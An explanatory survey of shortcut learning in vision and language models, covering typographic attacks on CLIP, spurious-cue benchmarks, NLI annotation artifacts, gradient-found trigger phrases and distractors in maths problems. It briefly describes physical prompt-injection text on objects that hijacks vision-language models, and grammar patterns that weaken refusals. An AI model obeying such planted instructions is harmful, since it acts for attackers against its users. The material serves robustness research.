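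In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the word "iPod" appears eight times over a picture of a meerkat. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces a similar error to a single unit that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog activated the unit, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. Adding text like this needs no computation, unlike making an adversarial patch. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note.

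*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled test of whether written words in photographs mislead models. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including traffic terms such as "no left turn". The researchers also made a copy of each photograph with the word painted over in the colour of the note. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word.

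On average, the word lowered the accuracy of 99 models of the CLIP type by 26 percentage points. Printing the same words digitally lowered it by 36 points. Larger notes did more damage. The researchers also tested 12 vision-language models, some of which appear below with one of OpenAI's CLIP models:

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
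| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The three LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row. Their higher accuracy suggests that the object is still recognisable from the encoder's output, and that a good language model can use that output. In a preliminary experiment, replacing the encoder with one that was less affected by the notes did not clearly help.

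The training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same design and training method but different collections of captioned pictures, and accuracy with the word visible ranged from 68% to 92%. A model trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7%, while one trained on pictures from that collection that an OpenAI CLIP model had rated as good matches for their captions scored 71.2%. CLIP can recognize written words in images, so it probably gives high ratings to pictures that contain the words of their captions. Selecting those pictures would strengthen the link between the writing in a picture and its correct caption, and so teach the new model the same shortcut.

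Later attacks use written instructions instead of wrong names. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, placed text on physical objects to mislead ten models that were answering questions, planning or navigating. The attacker didn't know what the user would ask and had no access to the model. The highest success rate was 98%. These attacks exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions as well as its ability to read, so a model that isn't fooled by a note that says "taxi" might still obey a written command.

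### Backgrounds and companion objects

Objects also tend to appear in particular places and with particular other objects. Butterflies often appear with flowers, and people holding ski poles are usually skiing. Researchers can build a test by breaking up such a pair. *ReactBench* (2026) finds candidate pairs by counting how often two objects occur together in annotated scenes, which works only for objects that somebody has annotated.

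Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, look for associations without such labels. They take a collection in which every picture fits a query, such as photographs of faces for the query "person", and let a CLIP-type model rank them by how well they match. One model captions the pictures, and another extracts details such as "smiling" or "tie". For each detail $e$, the researchers then compare its share of the top-ranked pictures with its share of the whole collection:

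$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

In the model AIMv2's top results for "person", Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 percentage points and smiling people by 12.3. On a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations the researchers could compare were in the same direction.

Errors in the captions need not invalidate the result. If the captioning model mentions a detail with probability $\alpha$ when it is present and $\beta$ when it is absent, the expected measured difference is $(\alpha-\beta)$ times the true one. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$, a true difference of 10 points shows up as 7. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. They may not be, since both models learned from captioned pictures and may share associations.

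### SpuriVerse

A ranking of faces doesn't show whether an association causes wrong answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the wrong answers instead. They built a test set called SpuriVerse in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue and proposed what the cue was. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.
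3. For each case, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, but only one would include a person with an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked that they matched the descriptions.
5. The researchers kept a case if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the cue.

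This left 124 patterns, each with one original picture and ten synthetic ones containing the cue, or 1,364 questions in all. The most eye-catching object in the scene misled the model in 37% of the patterns, and an object that usually appears with another misled it in 33%.

The last step checks that the cue itself causes the errors, but its results are noisy. A model that got each picture right half the time, with or without the cue, would still show a 30-point gap in the required direction about 13% of the time. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore have passed by chance, although they had already passed human review.

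All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below random guessing (40.7%) on the original pictures. The best two, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, reached 37.9%, and GPT-4o got 15.3%. GPT-4o had already got all the original questions wrong, so its low score is expected, and other models may make similar mistakes. The synthetic pictures avoid some of this selection. Scores on them ranged from 23.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 51.5% for o4-mini, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The gap was at least 30 points for every model, but the cues may not explain all of it, because ordinary questions may be easier for other reasons.

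Warning the models helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to list possible misleading features and answer without relying on them raised its accuracy on the originals from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking it only to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%.

The researchers then trained two models further on about 70% of the patterns and tested them on patterns that they had not seen. They compared several sets of training pictures:

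| Further training on | Llama: unseen patterns | Llama: ordinary questions | Qwen: unseen patterns | Qwen: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original pictures with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary together | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

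Here "Llama" is the 11-billion-parameter model, "Qwen" is Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and the columns for unseen patterns use original pictures. Training on the synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues that were not in the training data, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 16.6 points for Llama and 14.0 for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of that loss but reduced some of the gain on unseen cues.

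Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue, and that they had relied on shortcuts for part of their ordinary accuracy. The results fit another explanation equally well. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer in the synthetic training pictures, so a model could do well by learning to reject whatever answer the most prominent feature suggests. This new shortcut would carry over to unseen patterns and reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Pictures in which the cue is present and correct, such as an umbrella in heavy rain, would separate the two explanations, because only a model that looks at the whole scene would get them right.

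### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Dogs have four legs in nearly every photograph and description. A model can therefore say how many legs a dog has without counting them, and testing it on ordinary pictures can't reveal whether it counts.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added stripes to shoe logos, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards, game boards and optical illusions. They also made grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. Their average accuracy was 17.1% on the altered pictures and 2.1% on the altered animals. GPT-5, released later, reached 30.7% on the altered pictures. About 76% of all the answers from the first five models were the ones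 the researchers had predicted from the familiar version.

The background contributed to the errors. Removing or changing it raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, while writing the subject's name above the picture lowered accuracy to 12.6%. Poor visual perception was at most part of the problem. In tests of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, a simple classifier fitted to the image encoder's output distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The full model was right 49.7% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the extra leg, although it also distinguished four plain rectangles from five with 99.4% accuracy in pictures that involved no such editing.

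Models from 2026 do better on a similar test but still fall far short of people. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and in 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on altered ones, where the open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 64.6%. People scored 98.9% on normal pictures and 97.5% on altered ones. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes, but this can't explain the 48-point gap between people and the models' average on altered pictures.

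Missing parts misled the models more than extra ones. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question left the results almost unchanged, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Both results suggest that the models give the usual answer because they recognise the subject in the picture.

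### When the cue is reasonable evidence

One objection to these tests is that a sensible observer also uses labels and context. Suppose a jar holds white crystals that look slightly more like salt than sugar, with odds of 3 to 2, and its label reads "sugar". If such labels are right 99 times out of 100, the odds in favour of sugar are

$$\frac{99}{1}\times\frac{2}{3} = 66 \text{ to } 1.$$

A model that ignored a jar's label would make more mistakes, so relying on the label is not a fault. If someone has swapped the labels, people will be wrong too, and the jar isn't a crafted input in the sense used here.

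The clock with the "taxi" note is different because the object is clearly visible. If its appearance favours "clock" by 10,000 to 1, even a note that is right 99 times out of 100 leaves odds of about 101 to 1 for the clock. A model that answers "taxi" has given the writing too much weight or the object too little. The two-option format may exaggerate the error, though, because CLIP can't answer "a clock beside a note". It also makes fewer such mistakes when its labels are worded better.

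The same defence applies to the altered animals, because five-legged dogs are so rare that an observer with a poor view should answer "four". If models were weighing the evidence in this way, warning them that the pictures might be fake should change their answers a lot. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose only from 49.5% to 53.8%.

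## Text that exploits word and grammar cues

The tiny pixel changes that fool image models have no direct equivalent in text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient shows how to change those numbers to raise the loss, but the changed list almost never matches a real word, so the attacker has to choose among existing words.

Replacing one letter can change a sentence's meaning, as when "now" becomes "not", and replacing one digit can make a true date false. A perturbation budget counted in letters or words would allow both edits, so someone has to check that the correct answer hasn't changed. Researchers designed the early tests by hand, usually around a cue they suspected models of using.

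### Sentences that resemble the question

Jia and Liang built their distracting sentences from the questions. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the new sentence could not answer the original question. It then took a made-up answer from a fixed list and used about 50 grammar rules to combine it with the altered question into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and other workers rejected any sentence that contradicted the correct answer.

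For each question, Jia and Liang tried up to five approved sentences and kept the one that led to the worst answer. This version of the attack cut the sixteen models' average score to 36. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

People also did worse, scoring 79.5 compared with 92.6 on the original paragraphs. But that score counted the worst of several attempts, and each attempt was another chance to make an ordinary mistake. With one approved sentence picked at random, people scored 89.2, while the four models scored between 39.0 and 46.9.

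In another attack, a program searched for ten words that lowered the score, whether or not they made sense. The average score of the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. These strings worked much less well on models other than the one they were computed for, which scored between 25.0 and 60.9. The grammatical sentences transferred better, with other models scoring between 31.6 and 40.3. This suggests that the sentences exploited a weakness the models shared, while the strings partly exploited quirks of one model.

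Retraining one model on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different made-up answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, ignoring the last sentence and rejecting the made-up answers it had seen. Researchers have since added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems too.

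### Answering without the premise

Many other tests use natural language inference, the task in the MNLI dataset. A model is given two sentences, a premise and then a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral. To collect examples for MNLI and an older dataset, SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

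The workers who wrote the hypotheses developed habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates these with a premise about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are "at least three people" on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. Across the datasets, vague numbers often went with entailment, added purposes with neutral hypotheses, and negation with contradiction.

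To measure how much these habits reveal about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI test items and about 53% of MNLI items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have given about 35%. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes a wider survey by Adam Poliak and colleagues, in which hypothesis-only models did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

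A model that is also given the premise might not use these cues, so Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that this model used the same cues, although the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

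Deleting the easy items from the training data wouldn't necessarily help. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word would all be labeled entailment or neutral, so the word would become a cue for those labels.

### Word overlap

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) ran a more direct test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by reversing the word-overlap cue. In the MNLI training data, they found 2,419 pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these (89%), so a model could do well by assuming that overlap means entailment.

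Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. In half of them the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in the other half it doesn't, despite the overlap. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either role, so a model can't find the answer by asking which sentence is more plausible. They tested three versions of the shortcut on BERT, which had scored 84% on ordinary MNLI items:

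| The model assumes that a premise entails | Example where this is wrong | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

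Random guessing would score 50% in every category of HANS, because there are only two labels: the hypothesis follows from the premise, or it doesn't. BERT got every pair wrong when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, which they found harder than MNLI, while three people with training in linguistics averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so the overlap shortcut is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

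Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to about 100%. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT improved on some of the omitted templates but not others. It misclassified every entailed pair with a passive premise, probably because it had learned from the added examples that passive premises don't entail their hypotheses.

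In a 2026 experiment by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5% accuracy on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. Training it with product of experts raised the average to 54.3%, still close to guessing, with a spread of 19 points across three training runs.

### Reversing a telling word

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model sees a claim and a reason, and has to choose which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

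In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on choosing which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. BERT got 77% of the test items right in its best run, compared with 80% for people without training. This made Niven and Kao suspicious, because the task seems to require knowledge of the world that BERT had not been given. In 64% of all items, "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions, and that assumption was correct 61% of the time. BERT still got 71% right in its best run when given only the assumptions.

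Niven and Kao removed the cue by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes correct. Each word in the assumptions then appears equally often in right and wrong answers. A model that uses only the assumptions chooses the same one in both versions of an item, so it gets exactly one right.

After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on the new test, with a best score of 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. But the original training set had only 1,210 items, so the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from more data.

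### Searching for words with gradients

Gradients can also find telling words that nobody suspected. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a way to score every possible word swap at once. If a token has the embedding $e$ and a candidate replacement has the embedding $e'$, the swap changes the loss by approximately

$$(e'-e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e}L.$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the answer the attacker wants, so a negative result is good for the attacker. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The current word is at $(0.2, 0.5)$, the candidate is at $(0.6, 0.1)$, and the gradient is $(-1.5, 0.5)$. Replacing the current word with the candidate changes the embedding by $(0.4, -0.4)$, so the predicted change in the loss is $0.4\times(-1.5) + (-0.4)\times 0.5 = -0.8$.

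*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the alternative to the gradient formula is to run the model once for every possible word swap. For a ten-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that would take about 300,000 runs, while the formula needs one gradient calculation and some multiplication. The formula's estimate can be poor, though, because swapping a word changes the input a lot and the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. An attacker can correct for this by running the model on the most promising swaps.

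Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for trigger phrases that push a model towards one answer when added to almost any input. They started with a repeated filler word and used the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, to choose better replacement words until the phrase stopped improving. In an attack on a film review classifier, they excluded words that express an opinion, but adding three unrelated words to the start of each positive review still lowered accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

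Researchers used gradients to search for single words that would mislead models trained on SNLI. Adding one such word to the hypothesis lowered accuracy on entailed pairs from about 90% to below 2%, including on a model they had not used in the search. The most effective words were largely ones that SNLI's crowd workers had used more often with the label the attack was meant to produce. Adding words strongly associated with contradiction, chosen directly from the data without using gradients, lowered one model's accuracy on entailed pairs to below 4%.

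Triggers rarely turned contradictions into entailments. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models associated entailment with word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which a fixed trigger word can't increase for every pair.

Some of the fall in accuracy may have occurred because the added words changed the correct answer. A negation in front of a hypothesis can make it false, and an extra adjective can add a detail that the premise doesn't support, so a person might agree with the model's new answer. This problem is less likely in the film-review attack because its added words expressed no opinion.

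The phrases are also often ungrammatical, so simple filters can detect them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) therefore aims to generate phrases that read naturally.

### Newer models with words missing

A current language model may have read the well-known test sets during training, so it could score well from memory. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate memory from cues by deleting words. They removed every noun from inference items, which makes many of them difficult or impossible for people to label, and measured the share of above-chance performance that remained:

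$$R = 100\times\frac{s_{\text{altered}}-c}{s_{\text{original}}-c}.$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. A model whose accuracy falls from 83.3% to 58.3% on a task with three labels has an $R$ of 50.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. Hypothesis-only classifiers do poorly on it. In a comparison of ANLI with MNLI, systems that answer without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but between 14% and 29% on ANLI. GPT-4o, for example, kept 56% on MNLI and 26% on ANLI. Model size made little difference on MNLI, where a 32-billion-parameter model kept 70% and a 7-billion-parameter model kept 68%.

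Memorization does not seem to explain the gap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public training corpus for the premises and found that models kept no more of their performance on items whose premises appeared there than on the rest. They also made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote the hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models they tested kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The advantage reversed when they removed function words, which carry many of the cues, instead.

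Grok 4.7, one of the eight models, reasons before it answers. On the older datasets, it kept 43% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than any other model's. This is weak evidence that reasoning reduces reliance on cues, because it comes from one model and 400 items per task. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that a few solved examples were not enough to stop models using shortcuts in inference, and suggests that step-by-step reasoning may work better.

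When the nouns are hidden, it is reasonable for a model to guess from the remaining words. The experiment therefore shows that current models can use these cues, but not that they follow them when the full text points to another answer, which HANS and the test by Niven and Kao measured directly.

Models can also answer correctly with text missing because they already know relevant facts. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from two reasoning tests without the premises. Accuracy was 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0, where guessing gives 25%, and 40.0% on FOLIO, where guessing gives 33.3%. Their own test builds arguments from randomly chosen sentences, so factual knowledge helps little. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on it, while 18 people averaged 73.0%. So a recent model can do well without relying on known facts, although it may still use cues in the wording.

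Word overlap also affects how newer models represent sentences. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) took a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. They checked at each layer whether the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the two often weren't, even in the upper layers and after training to follow instructions.

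Models trained to measure similarity of meaning were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name, but performed poorly when it changed only a colour, a size or who did what to whom. These errors directly affect search engines that rank documents by these distances. They don't show that a model would answer a question about the sentences wrongly, since it may use other information.

### Grammar tied to a subject

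A sentence's grammatical pattern can act as a cue even when its individual words don't. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If geography questions in the training data often follow one pattern, a model may learn to treat that pattern as a sign that the answer is a place.

To separate grammar from meaning, the researchers compared five versions of each prompt. For "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France", the other four are:

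- **Synonyms:** "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" keeps the grammar and the meaning.
- **Antonyms:** "Where is Paris undefined?" keeps the grammar but breaks the meaning.
- **Nonsense:** "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" keeps the parts of speech but isn't a sensible sentence.
- **Paraphrase:** "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the grammar.

A model that had only memorised that Paris goes with France would answer "France" whatever the grammar. A model that relied on a link between grammar and topic would answer correctly even when the question made no sense, as long as its grammatical pattern was typical of the topic. It would do worse when the same fact appeared in a pattern from another topic.

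Shaib and colleagues created such a link on purpose. They trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples made from facts in Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern, so facts about countries looked different from facts about genres. The wording stated only that two things were associated, to keep the words from revealing the subject. The researchers then tested each fact in its own pattern and in one from another subject. The table gives accuracy for the versions trained to follow instructions, with the fact's own pattern before the arrow and the other pattern after it:

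| Version of the prompt | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Nonsense | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, but using the grammatical pattern of another subject cut it by 37 to 54 percentage points in the first three rows. Memorised facts can't explain the difference, because the facts were the same in both cases. The low scores on nonsense prompts are harder to explain by a shortcut based on parts of speech alone, because those prompts kept the same parts of speech. The models may have needed some of the familiar words as well as the grammar.

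The researchers also looked for the effect in models that they had not trained themselves. They used prompt patterns from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions, with two of its tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and inference (e-SNLI). They couldn't see which patterns a closed model had met in training. For each item, they therefore counted a pattern as belonging to the subject if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as foreign if it didn't. These are the results after they replaced words with synonyms:

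| Model | Sentiment140 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

This way of sorting causes some of the drop. If a prompt confuses a model for any reason, the same prompt with synonyms will probably confuse it too, even if the model has learned no link between grammar and subject. The drop from 85% to 48% is weaker evidence of such a link than a similar drop in the first experiment, where the researchers controlled the training data. Shaib and colleagues think Llama 4 Maverick's steady scores on e-SNLI suggest it memorised answers.

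They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models were trained on FlanV2. Of the models in the second table, only OLMo 2 definitely was. They also found that unfamiliar combinations of grammar and subject can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They did not test whether reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, make the same mistakes.

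## Irrelevant text that misleads reasoning models and AI graders

A distractor is text added to a problem that doesn't change the correct answer. Adding a single irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems noticeably lowered the accuracy of earlier language models. According to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), researchers have attributed such failures to models relying on shallow patterns in the text rather than stable abstract reasoning. The models may also be sensibly assuming that every fact matters, since people who write problems seldom include irrelevant ones.

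*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) includes a control that helps separate the effect of particular words from the effect of extra text. The model answered questions by choosing operations such as "next", "last" and "min", and certain words triggered certain operations. Between them, four meaningless phrases containing such words lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Meaningless phrases without those words lowered it only to 27.1%, so most of the drop came from the trigger words rather than the extra text.

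### Quantities that the answer doesn't need

A distractor test must add irrelevant text without changing the answer. To ensure this in their test, GSM-DC, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) build each problem as a graph before writing any text, as described in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second is calculated from the first. A program finds the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, then adds quantities outside that chain. The added quantities may depend on the chain but never feed back into it. Finally, the program turns every node into a sentence and shuffles the irrelevant sentences in with the others.

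In one problem, an arts campus has three T&T supermarkets, and a science park has one more Zion Market than that. The arts campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has Zion Markets, so it has 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 meat markets. The problem also gives the number of T&T supermarkets on an engineering campus and explains how to work out the number of seafood supermarkets on the arts campus, but neither affects the answer.

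The researchers tested six models with one to 15 distractors per problem. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got every step right 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with 15. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, so some solutions contained a faulty step but still ended with the right number.

The graph ensures that distractors don't change the answer, but they can still make the problem harder to read. With 15 distractors, a model has to pick out a few relevant sentences from many about similarly named shops. People also become slower and less accurate as distractors increase, so a model's drop in accuracy is, on its own, weak evidence that it follows a cue.

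### Three kinds of distractor in Bengali

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added distractors to Bengali versions of two sets of mathematics problems, MGSM and MSVAMP. Suppose a problem asks how many mangoes Rina has left after giving away 10 of her 18. The researchers used three kinds of distractor, which in this case might be:

- **A related quantity:** Rina's cousin has 12 mangoes.
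- **Another property of the same thing:** each mango weighs 200 grams.
- **An event with no effect:** Rina planned to buy five more mangoes but didn't.

GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers had not changed, which left 3,685 altered problems. The researchers tested seven models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after adding distractors for four of them:

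| Model | MGSM | MSVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4% → 13.7% | 53.7% → 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8% → 54.3% | 72.3% → 48.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 82.8% → 62.9% | 78.2% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 88.0% → 70.5% | 81.1% → 66.9% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most accurate model overall. When a problem contained distractors, the two reasoning models wrote almost twice as much but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

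GPT-4.1 found an average of 0.21 irrelevant quantities per problem in the ordinary problems that the researchers used to train their own models, compared with 2.7 in the altered test problems. A model that uses every number in a problem will therefore usually be right on ordinary problems. Assuming that every number matters is sensible given how people write problems, but it is a shortcut that fails once someone adds an irrelevant number.

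The assumption doesn't justify every error. Related quantities caused the most mistakes, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the type of model, but events with no effect also led to error rates of 27% to 86%. When a problem mentions mangoes that Rina didn't buy, a model has no reason to count them. Small models may have misread the Bengali, though, rather than deliberately used every number.

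Al Nazi and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 12B to write its solution as a graph. Training it to label each quantity as relevant or irrelevant raised its accuracy on MSVAMP problems with distractors from 60.4% to 65.4%, which was still 11 points lower than on the original problems without distractors. The labeling made almost no difference on the original problems.

### Documents that resemble the question

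Distractors can be separate from the problem itself. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on eleven sets of tasks, including mathematics, document search and tool use. The distractor was a random document, an unrelated chat history or a text written to resemble the question. The similar texts lowered every model's average score the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with chat histories and 38% with the similar texts.

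The largest drop was 81%, for a small, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, but the researchers' use of the harmonic mean exaggerates it. A single very low score can pull that mean down sharply, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary average fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

The results suggest that resemblance to the question acts as a cue, as it did for the older models that Jia and Liang misled with added sentences. As the distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models' answers grew longer. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the increase was not simply due to more input text.

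In a search task, the model is supposed to rely on the documents it receives, so a document's resemblance to the question can be a good reason to use it. A person might also trust a false document that seemed relevant. Mathematics problems are a cleaner test because they contain everything needed to solve them. On problems from the AIME, a US mathematics competition, the similar texts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.7% to 83.2% and DeepSeek R1's from 76.0% to 41.4%.

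Lee and colleagues examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention on simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant statistics added as distractors. A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to what it computes next. When the model answered wrongly, it had put much more weight on the distractor than when it answered correctly. This doesn't show that the attention caused the errors, because a model that has already started using an irrelevant number will attend to it as it continues the calculation. A better test would be to block attention to the distractor and check whether the correct answer returns.

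Newer models also have trouble with irrelevant material. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less accuracy than the other models. Qwen3-32B was the least robust, and a separate test of text length showed that most of its loss came from the irrelevant rules and little from the longer input.

### One sentence for any problem

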